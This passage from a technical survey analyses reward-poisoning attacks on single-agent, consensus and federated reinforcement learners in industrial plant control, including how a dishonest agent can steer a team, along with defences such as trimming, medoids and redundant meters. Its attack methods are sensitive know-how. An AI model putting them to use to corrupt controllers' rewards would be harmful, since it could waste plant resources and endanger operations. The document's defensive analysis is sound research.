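Liu and Lai's theorems give sufficient conditions for an attack to succeed, and their counterexamples show that attacks fail in some games, but these results do not establish exactly which games can be attacked. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a single agent in a linear Markov decision process. In this model, a list of numerical features describes each state and action, and both the reward and the next-state probabilities depend linearly on the features. The reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta_h$ contains their weights.

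The test looks for false weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target action the largest possible lead $\epsilon$ in Q value over every alternative. The weights must stay within a fixed size limit and leave the target's own rewards unchanged, so that the attacker has nothing to alter once the agent follows the target. If the largest achievable lead is positive, an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target with total reward corruption that grows more slowly than time. If it is zero or negative, at least one standard algorithm withstands every such attack without special defences. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such a task intrinsically robust.

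Features shared between actions can protect a learner from this kind of attack. Suppose a controller models its reward as proportional to flow, and that schedule 1 produces a flow of 1 and schedule 2 a flow of 0.5. The controller must then estimate the reward for schedule 1 as twice that for schedule 2, so the attacker cannot make schedule 1 look worse without also changing the estimate for schedule 2. A learner that stores a separate value for each action lacks this protection.

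The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the environment. The paper also describes a two-stage attack for an attacker who does not, with a cost that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. This attack requires a particular type of learner and several conditions on the data. If it fails, the task may still be vulnerable to another attack.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, including a running robot and a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a model to produce approximately linear features. The attacker reached the intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of the versions that the test classified as vulnerable. By the same measure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of those classified as robust.

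The same task could receive either label, depending on the features that a training run happened to produce. The robustness is therefore a property of the representation, and the authors caution that it may not carry over to the original task. An engineer could use the test to compare representations before training, but should still protect the reward channel even if the result is favourable. The test also does not cover settings with several agents, where each agent's reward depends on the others' changing policies.

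### How the premises fit a plant

Full coverage is the least realistic premise for data from a working plant. Operators avoid wasteful and dangerous combinations of settings, so the historian may contain no record of them. Full coverage is also unlikely because ten controllers with five settings each have nearly 9.8 million joint actions in every state. The guaranteed form of Wu and colleagues' attack would fail on a log with these gaps.

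In a simulator, however, agents can try any combination without risk. Yokogawa trained the Fadhili agents in one. Stored simulator data may come much closer to full coverage than plant data, so an attacker who can reach the training server may be better placed than one in the control room. Missing records are also a weak defence, because a learner with poor data on a combination has to estimate its value, and the estimate may be wrong even without an attack.

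Bounded rewards are realistic because pressures, flows and power readings have physical limits, and software can reject a reward outside the range those limits imply. This check works best against live attacks, where it creates a performance floor below which an attacker cannot teach a behaviour with little tampering. It does little for stored data, as the altered pump table shows. Many harmful targets are also only mediocre, so the floor may not block them. For example, a schedule that wastes 10% of a plant's steam may be well above it.

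Whether an attacker can reach every agent's reward depends on how the system distributes it. With separate rewards, an attacker who can alter only pump A's records must change them by a total of 220 to move pump A to schedule 2. Pump B does not move, and the true combined reward falls from 6 to 3. If both pumps learn from one stored value, the mean of their rewards, the attacker needs to alter only that value. The attack with the smallest total change lowers it from 3 to 1.4 when both run schedule 1 and raises it from 0 to 1.6 when both run schedule 2. With 100 records per joint action, the total change is 320, and both pumps move. A shared reward is simpler for engineers, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to move both pumps. Rewards that separate companies keep in separate databases are harder to poison together, but a common historian removes much of that advantage.

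The assumption that the agents are rational is mild in one respect, because an agent that cannot find a dominant action in clean data would be of little use as a controller. But the proofs also assume that learners either keep a separate estimate for each state and action or have a guaranteed limit on regret. Industrial agents usually rely on neural networks, which offer neither. A network may fail to learn the behaviour the attacker wants, or it may generalise a false reward to similar situations that the attacker never altered. Experiments on such learners are needed to find out which effect is larger, because the theorems do not cover them.

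All these results also show only what the agents will choose. In a plant, fixed limits, alarms and interlocks stand between that choice and the valve. These safeguards would probably stop a target policy that drives a pressure out of bounds, but they would not stop a wasteful schedule that stays within every limit.

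## Proofs about one dishonest agent inside a learning team

A dishonest member of a consensus-learning team needs to change only its own reward, whereas an outside attacker who uses the linear program has to reach the stored rewards of every agent in the target. The other team members cannot see the dishonest agent's reward, so they have no direct way to check the parameters that agent sends them.

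### One step of consensus learning

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, analyse a consensus algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. Every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. Besides its policy and its critic, it keeps an estimate $\bar r(s,a;\lambda_i)$ of the team's average reward, with parameters $\lambda_i$. It needs this estimate because its own reward does not tell it whether an action was good for the team. At each step, agent $i$ does the following:

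1. It observes the new state $s'$, the joint action $a$ and its own reward $r_i$.
2. It moves its estimate of the team reward towards its own reward: $\tilde\lambda_i=\lambda_i+\alpha\,(r_i-\bar r(s,a;\lambda_i))\,f(s,a)$. Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $f(s,a)$ a list of features that describe the state and action.
3. It corrects its critic in the same way, using the prediction error $\delta_i$ that its own reward produces: $\tilde w_i=w_i+\alpha\,\delta_i\,\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of the state.
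4. It updates its policy, using the estimated team reward in place of its own. An action becomes more likely if $\bar r(s,a;\lambda_i)+\gamma V(s';w_i)-V(s;w_i)$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.
5. It exchanges $\tilde\lambda_i$ and $\tilde w_i$ with its neighbours and takes weighted averages, such as $\lambda_i\leftarrow\sum_j c_{ij}\tilde\lambda_j$, where the weights $c_{ij}$ add up to 1.

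The attacker in the paper follows the same steps, except that it learns from a reward it chooses itself and skips the averaging in step 5. It still sends its parameters to all the other agents.

### Why the whole team follows

Suppose pump A is dishonest and its goal is to make both pumps run the wasteful schedule 2. It uses a made-up reward of 3 when both pumps run schedule 2 and 0 otherwise. Its estimates soon match these values and stay there. Pump B is honest and gives equal weight to both pumps' parameters.

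Joint schedule 2 really earns 0, so pump B's own experience moves its estimate for that schedule towards 0 by a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance. The averaging then moves the estimate halfway to 3. If this happens at every step, the estimate settles at $3/(1+\alpha)$, which is 2.97 for a step size of 0.01. By the same calculation, pump B's estimate for joint schedule 1, which really earns 3, settles at 0.03. Pump B therefore learns schedule 2, although every reward it received was genuine. Schedule 1 is dominant under pump B's own reward, but this does not protect pump B, because its policy follows the estimated team reward.

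The honest agents' rewards enter through a step size that shrinks over time, whereas the weight they give to the attacker's parameters does not shrink. Figura and colleagues proved that, for any fixed policy, all agents' estimates converge to the unique solution of

$$F^\top D^{s,a}\,(R^j-F\lambda)=0,\qquad \Phi^\top D^{s}\,(R^j_\pi+\gamma P_\pi\Phi w-\Phi w)=0.$$

The matrices $F$ and $\Phi$ hold the features, $D^{s,a}$ and $D^s$ record how often the agents visit each situation, and $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states. $R^j$ lists the attacker's average rewards for each state and joint action, and $R^j_\pi$ averages them over the agents' current policies. The first equation makes $\lambda$ the least-squares fit to the attacker's reward, and the second does the equivalent for the critic. The only rewards in either equation are the attacker's, whereas an honest team would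 use the average of all agents' rewards.

The proof first shows that the parameters stay bounded. It then shows that the attacker's parameters converge as a lone learner's would, because the attacker uses nothing from the other agents. Finally, it shows that the differences between agents shrink to zero, so all agents reach the attacker's values. The policies, which change more slowly than the estimates, converge to a point that approximately maximises the attacker's objective, at least locally.

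Team size matters when the step size stays constant, as it often does in practice, even though it does not appear in the equations. In a fully connected team of $n$ agents with equal weights, the honest estimate for joint schedule 2 would settle at $3/(1+(n-1)\alpha)$ if all the honest agents earned 0. With 100 agents and a step size of 0.01, that is 1.51, about half of what the attacker wants. As the step size falls towards zero, the estimate rises to 3 for a team of any size.

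The theorem assumes exactly one attacker, linear estimates with the same features for every agent, bounded rewards, and a network that is connected on average. The agents must also keep trying every action with some probability. The attacker is mild, which makes the restriction to one attacker less reassuring. This attacker sends the same values to everyone and learns competently from a fixed reward, while an agent that sent arbitrary values would have more options.

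Figura and colleagues tested the attack with five agents on a 6 by 6 grid. Each agent had a target cell and was penalised for its distance from that cell and for collisions. The agents used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and trained for 200 episodes. All five reached their cells when there was no attacker, but only the attacker reached its cell when there was one. The attacker pursued its own ordinary reward, which depended on the others only through collisions, so the honest agents had almost no reason to look for their own cells. An agent that was merely selfish, or whose averaging routine had failed, could have the same effect.

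### Trimming extreme values

A common defence is for each agent to discard the most extreme values it receives before averaging. Suppose an agent has four honest values for one parameter, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and one dishonest value, −10. The mean of the honest values is 3.0, but the mean of all five is 0.4. The trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, is (2.9 + 3.0 + 3.0)/3, or about 2.97, so trimming removes nearly all of the error.

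If the liar sends 2.8 instead of −10, the trimmed mean is still 2.97, because trimming again removes the liar's value as the lowest and the honest 3.1 as the highest. The liar can therefore lower the result by 0.03 with any value below the honest ones, and raise it by the same amount with any value above 3.1.

This influence grows when honest agents differ. Suppose the four honest values are 1, 2, 4 and 5 because the machines do different jobs. Their mean is still 3. A liar that sends 0.9 lowers the trimmed mean to 2.33, and one that sends 5.1 raises it to 3.67. The possible error is now 0.67, twenty times as large, and neither lie stands out from the honest values.

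Trimming can also cause harm when nobody lies. If the −10 comes from an honest agent whose machine is overheating, 0.4 is the correct team average, and the trimmed mean of 2.97 hides the failing machine from the team.

The designers also have to choose how many values to discard. If they discard one at each end because they expect one liar, but there are two, the values might be −10, −10, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and the trimmed mean would be −1.33. Discarding two at each end would give 3.0, but would use only one of the five values.

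### Why trimming each parameter separately can fail

An estimate usually has many parameters, and an agent can trim each one separately. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which this fails. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and each receives 4 less in state 1, which could represent a fault. The two states are equally likely. The agents estimate the team reward as $\lambda_1+\lambda_2 s$, so the correct parameters are 2 and −4. A fourth agent always sends 5 and −10.

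The liar's 5 is the highest value for the first parameter, so it drops out together with the lowest honest value, which raises the average. Its −10 is the lowest value for the second parameter, so it drops out with the highest honest value, which lowers that average. In state 1, the two errors largely cancel, so the agents' experience there does little to correct them. Working through the updates shows that the parameters settle at 3.5 and −6. The agents then estimate that the team earns 3.5 in state 0, more than any honest agent receives there.

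The defence that Figura and colleagues propose reduces each neighbour's message to a single number before trimming. In step 2 of the algorithm, an honest agent can move its parameters only in the direction of the feature list $f$, which all the agents know. How far it moves depends on its prediction error. Once the agents' parameters agree, agent $i$ can therefore work out the error of its neighbour $j$ from the parameters that $j$ sends:

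$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{f^\top(\tilde\lambda_j-\lambda_i)}{\alpha\,\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

This is an approximation until they agree. Agent $i$ then discards up to $H$ of the numbers above its own and up to $H$ below it, where $H$ is the number of attackers the team is meant to withstand. It averages the rest, including its own, and updates its parameters in the direction $f$ by that average. It updates the critic the same way. A dishonest agent can still send any parameters, but it can no longer push one parameter up and another down independently. In the researchers' simulation of the example, the agents no longer overestimated the reward.

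Reducing the message to one number also avoids the need for a very large number of honest agents. Methods that completely remove the effect of false vectors need a number of honest agents that grows with the number of attackers multiplied by the number of parameters, so for a critic with thousands of parameters, no plant would have enough controllers.

### What the defence guarantees

The theorem covers Byzantine agents, which may take any action and send any values, including different values to different neighbours. There may be at most $H$ of them, and the network must be $(2H+1)$-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that receives messages from at least $2H+1$ agents outside its group.

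For one attacker, the required number is three. A fully connected team of four fails the test when split into two pairs, because each agent has only two others outside its pair. A fully connected team of five passes. In general, a fully connected team needs at least $4H+1$ members, so fewer than a quarter of them may be dishonest. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a plant with two or three learning controllers.

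If the conditions hold, the honest agents' estimates come to agree with each other and end up within a bounded distance of the values that fit the honest agents' average reward. If the attackers' policies also eventually stop changing, the honest agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood of a local maximum of their team objective. This objective takes the attackers' behaviour as given, so if a dishonest controller keeps a valve shut, for example, the others learn to work around the valve.

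The neighbourhood is bounded but can still be large. Its size depends on how unevenly the trimming weights the honest agents, and it grows with the differences between their rewards, as in the example with 1, 2, 4 and 5. If all honest agents receive the same reward at every step, the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point, and lies in the messages do no lasting harm to the estimates. But agents with identical rewards have little need to exchange reward estimates, so consensus learning is most useful when rewards differ, which is also when the guarantee is weakest.

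Figura and colleagues tested a neural-network version with five agents on a 6 by 6 grid, over 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. This version uses the single-number method only in the output layer and trims the parameters of the hidden layers separately, so the theorem does not apply to it. They compared no trimming ($H=0$) with $H=1$ in four scenarios and averaged five runs of each.

| Scenario | Without trimming | With $H=1$ |
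|---|---|---|
| All agents are honest | Near-optimal policies | Nearly identical |
| One agent pursues only its own reward | The team serves that agent's goal | The team pursues its own goal |
| One agent sends constant parameters | Poor performance | The attack fails |
| One agent trains its messages on the negative of the others' rewards | The team learns to lower its own return | Near-optimal policies |

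The results are encouraging, particularly in the last scenario, where the attacker knows the whole problem. But in these tests $H$ was always at least the true number of attackers, and no attacker designed its messages to exploit the trimming rule.

### Choosing a central vector instead

Agents can also combine vectors by taking the medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022), each agent adopts the medoid of its own and its neighbours' critic parameters and does the same for the policy parameters. Because the medoid is a complete vector from one agent, a dishonest agent cannot distort it one parameter at a time.

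The soft medoid is a weighted average in which a vector's weight falls exponentially with its total distance to the others:

$$s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\big)}.$$

A low temperature $T$ makes the soft medoid behave like the medoid, and a high one makes it behave like the ordinary mean. Suppose four honest agents send 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and the liar sends −10. The medoid is 3.0. With $T=1$, the soft medoid is also about 3.0, because the liar's weight is practically zero. A smaller lie does more damage in this example, since a value of 2.8 gets a weight of 16% and lowers the soft medoid to 2.97.

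Bhowmick and colleagues proved that the result stays bounded as long as the dishonest neighbours are outnumbered by the honest agents, including the agent itself. With five vectors, for example, the bound holds even if two are arbitrarily wrong. They acknowledge that this does not establish how well the agents perform under attack. Their convergence proofs assume that there is no attacker.

They also claim that combining parameters never increases the agents' total estimation error, but this is not true in general. Suppose the estimates of three agents are too high by 0, 1 and 1.1. The medoid is the estimate that is 1 too high. If all three agents adopt it, the total error rises from 2.1 to 3, and only the largest error falls.

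In the simulations, eight agents learned to control a running robot or balance a pendulum, each in its own copy of the task. The attacker knew the network and the learning settings, and it rewrote the parameters that agent 6 sent to agent 0. If the parameters are simply averaged, such an attacker can calculate exactly what to send to produce the mean it wants. For example, if four honest values add up to 12 and the attacker wants the mean of all five to be 2, it sends −2. Against the median, the attack is weaker because the attacker's value must also stay in the middle of the list for each parameter.

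The soft medoid earned the highest reward under both attacks, while the medoid's performance deteriorated. Neither attack targeted medoids, so the comparison favours them. Unlike in consensus learning, all the agents here learn the same kind of task separately, so one neighbour's parameters can be a complete solution. In a team with different rewards, the medoid would select the parameters of whichever agent was most central, regardless of the other agents' rewards.

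### Poisoned rewards in federated learning

In federated reinforcement learning, agents communicate through a central server instead of with neighbours. Each agent trains on its own copy of a task and sends its model to the server, which averages the models and sends the result back as everyone's new starting point. The agents do not affect each other's environments, so they are not playing a Markov game. A manufacturer might use this method to train controllers for identical machines at several sites without collecting the raw data.

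In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) study what happens when one agent learns from false rewards. They suggest that an attacker could buy an IoT device, join the system and feed false signals to the device's sensors. The attacker does not need to know how the environment works.

At each local step, the attacker collects genuine rewards $R$ and calculates the learning objective $J$, which measures how well the policy is doing. It then changes the rewards in the direction that lowers $J$ fastest:

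$$\hat R=R-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_R J}{\lVert\nabla_R J\rVert}.$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the combined size of the changes in one sequence of rewards, measured as the Euclidean length of the vector of those changes. With a budget of 1 spread evenly over 200 rewards, each reward changes by only about 0.07.

If the agents use critics, the attacker trains a public critic on the false rewards and sends it to the server. It also trains a private critic on the true rewards and keeps it. The attacker needs the private critic to keep track of the true values, because the server's model replaces the public critic at the start of every round.

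Ma and colleagues proved that the attack lowers the team's performance if the server takes a plain average, each agent makes one local update per round and the attacker intervenes only in the last round. The proof also requires the attacker's budget to be below $2\lambda_\theta B/(nL_r)$, where $\lambda_\theta$ is the learning rate, $n$ is the number of agents and $L_r$ measures how sharply the objective can bend as the rewards change. $B$ must be positive, which roughly means that the attacker's change to its own rewards pushes the shared policy in a harmful direction. The theorem guarantees some loss but no minimum amount, and the budget limit shrinks as the team grows.

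Team size mattered in the experiments, which covered standard control tasks, from balancing a pole to making simulated robots walk. Each experiment had five runs, with 200 rounds of five local steps.

| Attacker's budget | Largest team that one attacker damaged |
|---|---|
| 1, agents without critics | 4 agents when balancing a pole or hopping, 3 when balancing a pendulum or walking |
| 1, agents with critics | 3 agents when balancing a pendulum, 4 in the other tasks |
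| 100 | A team of 100 agents |

A budget of 1 equals the largest reward for a single action in the two balancing tasks, while one action in a lunar-landing task can earn 100. The small-budget attack on the pole-balancing team failed once the team had five agents. Random reward changes and an adapted single-agent attack did less damage. With several attackers, the effect stayed about the same as long as their share of the team did.

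This dilution contrasts with the consensus theorem, in which one agent eventually controls a team of any size. The federated attacker restarts from the shared model in every round, so its false rewards affect the team only through its own share of the average. The consensus attacker's influence accumulates because it never accepts the shared values. Whether a member can refuse the team's update may therefore matter more to an engineer than the number of members.

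Ma and colleagues tested an existing defence from federated learning, in which the server gives less weight to models that seem unreliable. It reduced the damage in pole balancing, hopping and walking, but failed on the running robot, the most complicated task in that comparison.

### Attacks on defended teams

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on the model updates that agents send, not on their rewards. The attack tries to change the direction of the combined update rather than move it as far as possible. It did significant damage even when the server used aggregation rules designed to tolerate dishonest agents. The attacker has to know which rule the server uses, and the attack only degrades performance, without teaching a chosen policy. The paper also proposes a defence that combines an ensemble of policies, and proves that it resists attacks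 under what it calls mild assumptions.

Two more recent papers also cover teams without a server. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn Q values. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents with separate policies and critics when the links between agents are attacked.

In a plant, cryptographic signatures expose messages altered on the links between controllers, but they do not help against a controller that an attacker has taken over, because that controller signs its false parameters with a valid key. The other controllers then have to rely on robust averaging or on detectors that monitor its behaviour.

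## What can be guaranteed when the reward cannot be trusted

Robust averaging works because most agents in the team are uncorrupted. A controller whose own reward may be false has no such majority to rely on. Everitt and colleagues proved that it cannot be guaranteed to perform well unless its designers can assume something about the corruption. Every defence with a proof therefore relies on such an assumption, and the guarantee applies to a plant only if the assumption holds there.

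### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose pump B runs schedule 1, and pump A receives a reward of 3 when it runs schedule 1 and a reward of 2 when it runs schedule 2, on a scale from 0 to 3. These rewards may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0 and 1, with the corruption turning every reward $r$ into $3-r$. Pump A receives the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both. At each step, its true rewards in the two cases add up to 3, as either 3 + 0 or 2 + 1, so over 100 steps they add up to 300. Any change in behaviour that raises its total in one case therefore lowers its total in the other by the same amount.

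The general proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image in this way. It shows that if any reward function and any corruption function are possible, no learning rule can have a worst-case regret, measured in true reward, below half that of the worst rule.

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues studied easy tasks in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, most states give high rewards, and only a few rewards are false. They constructed examples where the agent's regret per step still approaches $1-1/N$ on a scale from 0 to 1, where $N$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, so 100 such states give 0.99. The result also applies to an agent that knows its rewards may be false and tries to infer the true ones, because it learns a state's reward only by being in that state, and observations in other states cannot reveal that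 the reward is falsely high.

### How many independent sources it takes

The agent can avoid this problem if it gets evidence about the same reward from several sources. Suppose at most $q$ sources are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state has either a source that is known to be safe or more than $2q$ sources in total. In the second case, the correct sources outnumber the corrupt ones. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, its regret per step can fall to zero. In the proof, the agent may act at random until it has seen all the evidence, which an operator would allow only in a simulator.

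In their model, the sources are other states in which the agent receives information, for instance from a supervisor who assesses its behaviour in the laboratory. The same counting applies to meters. If a plant has two power meters and at most one can be false, agreement between them proves that both are right, but disagreement does not reveal which one is wrong. A third meter makes it possible to identify the wrong one. In practice, correct meters differ slightly, so software would take the median instead of a strict majority vote.

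The number $q$ must include everything that one fault or one intruder can corrupt. Three meters that send their readings through the same gateway give no protection against someone who controls it, because all three readings can be false and still agree. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent cannot distinguish consistent corruption of every source from no corruption. The same problem arises with three meters from one vendor if a faulty firmware update reaches them all. Each such group therefore counts as a single source. To withstand the loss of any one network or any one vendor, a plant needs three meters, no two of which share a network or a vendor. A cheaper option may be one safe source, such as a reference meter that a technician connects by hand from time to time, provided that nobody can change the installed meters' behaviour between visits.

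If a second source is not available, the agent can limit the damage by being less greedy. A quantilising agent first visits all the states, then chooses at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. An attacker who has planted one irresistible false reward will then rarely catch it. If at most a fraction $f$ of the states is corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the regret per step below

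$$1-\big(1-\sqrt f\big)^2,$$

which is about 0.06 for 0.1% of states and 0.19 for 1%. This requires high rewards to be common: at least half the states must pay at least half the maximum, three-quarters must pay at least a quarter, and so on. A plant with many nearly equivalent settings may come close to that, but one with a single good operating point will not. The simple version also assumes that the agent can remain in a state of its choice. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version, but consider it unsuitable for practical use.

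### Working back from the attacker's goal

Instead of adding sources, a defender can make use of what the attacker was trying to achieve. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible to make a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ the best one by a margin $\iota$. Let $J(\pi;R)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$, which is its expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that it is on the same scale as a single reward. From the true rewards $\dot R$, the attacker computes the poisoned rewards $\hat R$ by solving

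$$\min_R\;\lVert R-\dot R\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi^\dagger;R)\ge J(\pi;R)+\iota\;\text{ for every other deterministic }\pi.$$

The defender sees only $\hat R$. It asks which true rewards would have led this attacker to produce exactly $\hat R$, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score over all of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_R\;J(\pi;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\mathcal A(R,\pi^\dagger,\iota),$$

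where $\mathcal A$ stands for the attacker's calculation. The defender does not need to be told the target, because it is the best policy under the poisoned rewards.

An attacker who wants to change the rewards as little as possible stops once the target policy leads by the required margin $\iota$, so a lead of exactly $\iota$ over some alternative suggests that the attacker has reversed that comparison. Suppose pump B stays on schedule 1, and the attacker wants pump A to prefer schedule 2 by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change, measured as a Euclidean distance, lowers pump A's reward for schedule 1 from 3 to 2.45 and raises its reward for schedule 2 from 2 to 2.55. A defender who knows the margin infers that the true rewards are $2.45+\alpha$ and $2.55-\alpha$ for some unknown $\alpha\ge0$. If the defender ran schedule 2 more than half the time, its worst-case reward would have no lower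 bound, since $\alpha$ could be arbitrarily large. Running each schedule half the time gives the best worst-case reward, 2.5 for every value of $\alpha$. The target policy would earn 2 and the optimal policy 3, so the defence halves the loss.

For tasks with many states, Banihashem and colleagues turned this reasoning into a linear program. Let $\psi^\pi$ list how often policy $\pi$ visits each pair of state and action, and let $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ be the target policy with its action in state $s$ changed to $a$. The defender solves

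$$\max_\psi\;\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi^\dagger},\,\psi\rangle\ge0$$

for every pair $(s,a)$ where the target leads by exactly $\iota$, with $\psi$ restricted to visit frequencies that some policy can produce. The resulting policy $\pi_D$ comes with a certificate:

$$J(\pi_D;\dot R)\;\ge\;J(\pi_D;\hat R).$$

The defence policy performs at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, so the defender can calculate a lower bound on its true performance without seeing a true reward. This does not guarantee that the policy is good, or that it always outperforms the attacker's target policy. Banihashem and colleagues proved bounds on the remaining loss, but these require a further condition, without which the defence can do worse than the target policy.

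The defender must know how the environment works, including all transition probabilities, and needs an upper limit $\iota_D$ on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the defence has no effect. With $\iota_D=0.2$, an attacker who chooses a margin of 0.3 can make pump A run schedule 2 all the time by moving each reward by 0.65 instead of 0.55, only 0.1 more. If the limit is too high and nobody has attacked, the defender may mistake a small genuine advantage for tampering and split pump A's time between two schedules when one is better.

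The certificate also depends on how the attacker measures effort. Wu and colleagues' attacker, for example, minimises the sum of the absolute changes, so spreading the 1.1 over both rewards takes the same effort as adding it all to one. Suppose the attacker leaves the 3 unchanged and raises the 2 to 3.1. The defender again splits its time equally, which is the same sensible compromise as before, but the certificate is now false because it guarantees a score of at least 3.05 and the true score is 2.5.

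In a four-state example, the optimal policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards, the defence policy 0.03 and the target policy −0.42. (The figure's caption gives −0.42 as the target's score under the poisoned rewards, but this must be a slip, because the target is the best policy under those rewards.) In two larger simulated tasks, with 9 and 18 states, the defence clearly improved on the target whenever the defender's limit was high enough. Rewards computed from real sensors always contain some noise, and adding random noise to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because it relies on exact leads that noise obscures. The defence still did better than no defence.

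These results are for one agent in a fixed environment. If both pumps faced this attack and each split its time equally between its two schedules, all four combinations would be equally common and each pump would earn an average of 1.5, midway between the 0 the attacker wants and the 3 it could earn. The theorem does not guarantee this outcome, because pump A's true score now depends on what pump B does.

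### Correcting random misreports

A faulty meter has no goal to infer, but its errors may follow stable probabilities. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe them with a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that the agent receives reward level $k$ when the true level is $j$. If the matrix has an inverse, the agent can replace each reported level by a surrogate reward,

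$$R_{\text{surrogate}}=C^{-1}R,$$

where $R$ lists the true reward levels. The average of the surrogate rewards then equals the true reward.

Suppose that whenever pump A's true reward is 3, its meter has a 40% chance of failing and reporting 0, while rewards of 0 and 2 are always reported correctly. Schedule 1 then appears to earn 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, less than the 2 from schedule 2, so pump A would learn the wasteful schedule even without an attack. The correction changes every reported 3 to a 5 and leaves reports of 0 and 2 unchanged. Schedule 1 then averages 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is its true reward.

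Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal policy, but it can require up to about $1/\det(C)^2$ times as much data. The determinant here is 0.6, so pump A may need nearly three times as many samples. With only two reward levels, the determinant is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. When that sum is 1, the method fails because a report contains no information about the true reward.

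If the engineers do not know the matrix, the agent can estimate it from repeated reward readings for the same state and action, but only if the true reward for that pair never varies. In tests on five Atari games, estimated surrogate rewards raised the average score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the error model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, but still uses a fixed matrix.

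A strategic attacker does not have to follow a fixed matrix. Suppose someone changes the reward for joint schedule 1 from 3 to 1.9 every time. The repeated readings agree, so the estimation procedure finds no errors and leaves the 1.9 in place. The attacker can also imitate a random fault while the engineers estimate the matrix, then change behaviour once they have finished. Wang and colleagues mention adversaries who reverse the reward, which a matrix can describe. The engineers can undo a reversal they know about, but from the rewards alone they cannot tell which of the two mirror-image worlds they are in.

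### Learning from partly corrupted records

Guarantees for several agents usually hold only if the attacker can change no more than a limited share of the dataset. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker reads all the records and then changes up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of them in any way, with $\epsilon$ below one half. Each record holds two runs and, instead of numerical rewards, a label for each agent showing which run an evaluator judged better for it. The probability that the evaluator prefers the first run rises with that run's lead in total reward. If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is about 73%.

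The aim is a joint policy with a small Nash gap, the total that the agents could gain if each changed its own policy while the others kept theirs:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big(\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\Big).$$

$V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward. The gap is 2 when both pumps run schedule 2, because each could gain 1 by switching, and 0 when both run schedule 1.

The algorithm first estimates each agent's reward function, leaving out records that fit badly. It then works backwards through the steps of the task with another robust estimator, making low estimates of the value of each joint policy and high estimates of the value of deviating from it. It chooses the joint policy with the smallest gap between the two. A policy's gap is small only if deviating from it appears to gain little, even on optimistic assumptions.

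How well this works depends on what the clean records cover. Uniform coverage means they contain information about every direction in the feature space of states and joint actions. Unilateral coverage requires them to cover only a Nash equilibrium and the cases where one agent departs from it. For the pumps, that means joint schedule 1 and the two mixed combinations, but not joint schedule 2. For ten controllers with five settings each and a separate feature for every joint action, unilateral coverage needs only 41 of the millions of joint actions in each state. Covering the equilibrium alone is not enough, because an agent could not tell whether departing from it would increase its reward.

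| Coverage | Solution | Growth of the error with $\epsilon$ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash equilibrium | almost proportional to $\epsilon$ | must compare all joint policies |
| Unilateral | Nash equilibrium | proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ | must compare all joint policies |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated equilibrium | proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ | much faster (quasi-polynomial) |

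In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate their actions through a shared random signal, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. All three bounds also grow with the number of agents. Each contains a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, but more data does not remove the term that depends on the corrupted fraction $\epsilon$. With weak coverage, halving that term requires cutting $\epsilon$ to a quarter of its value.

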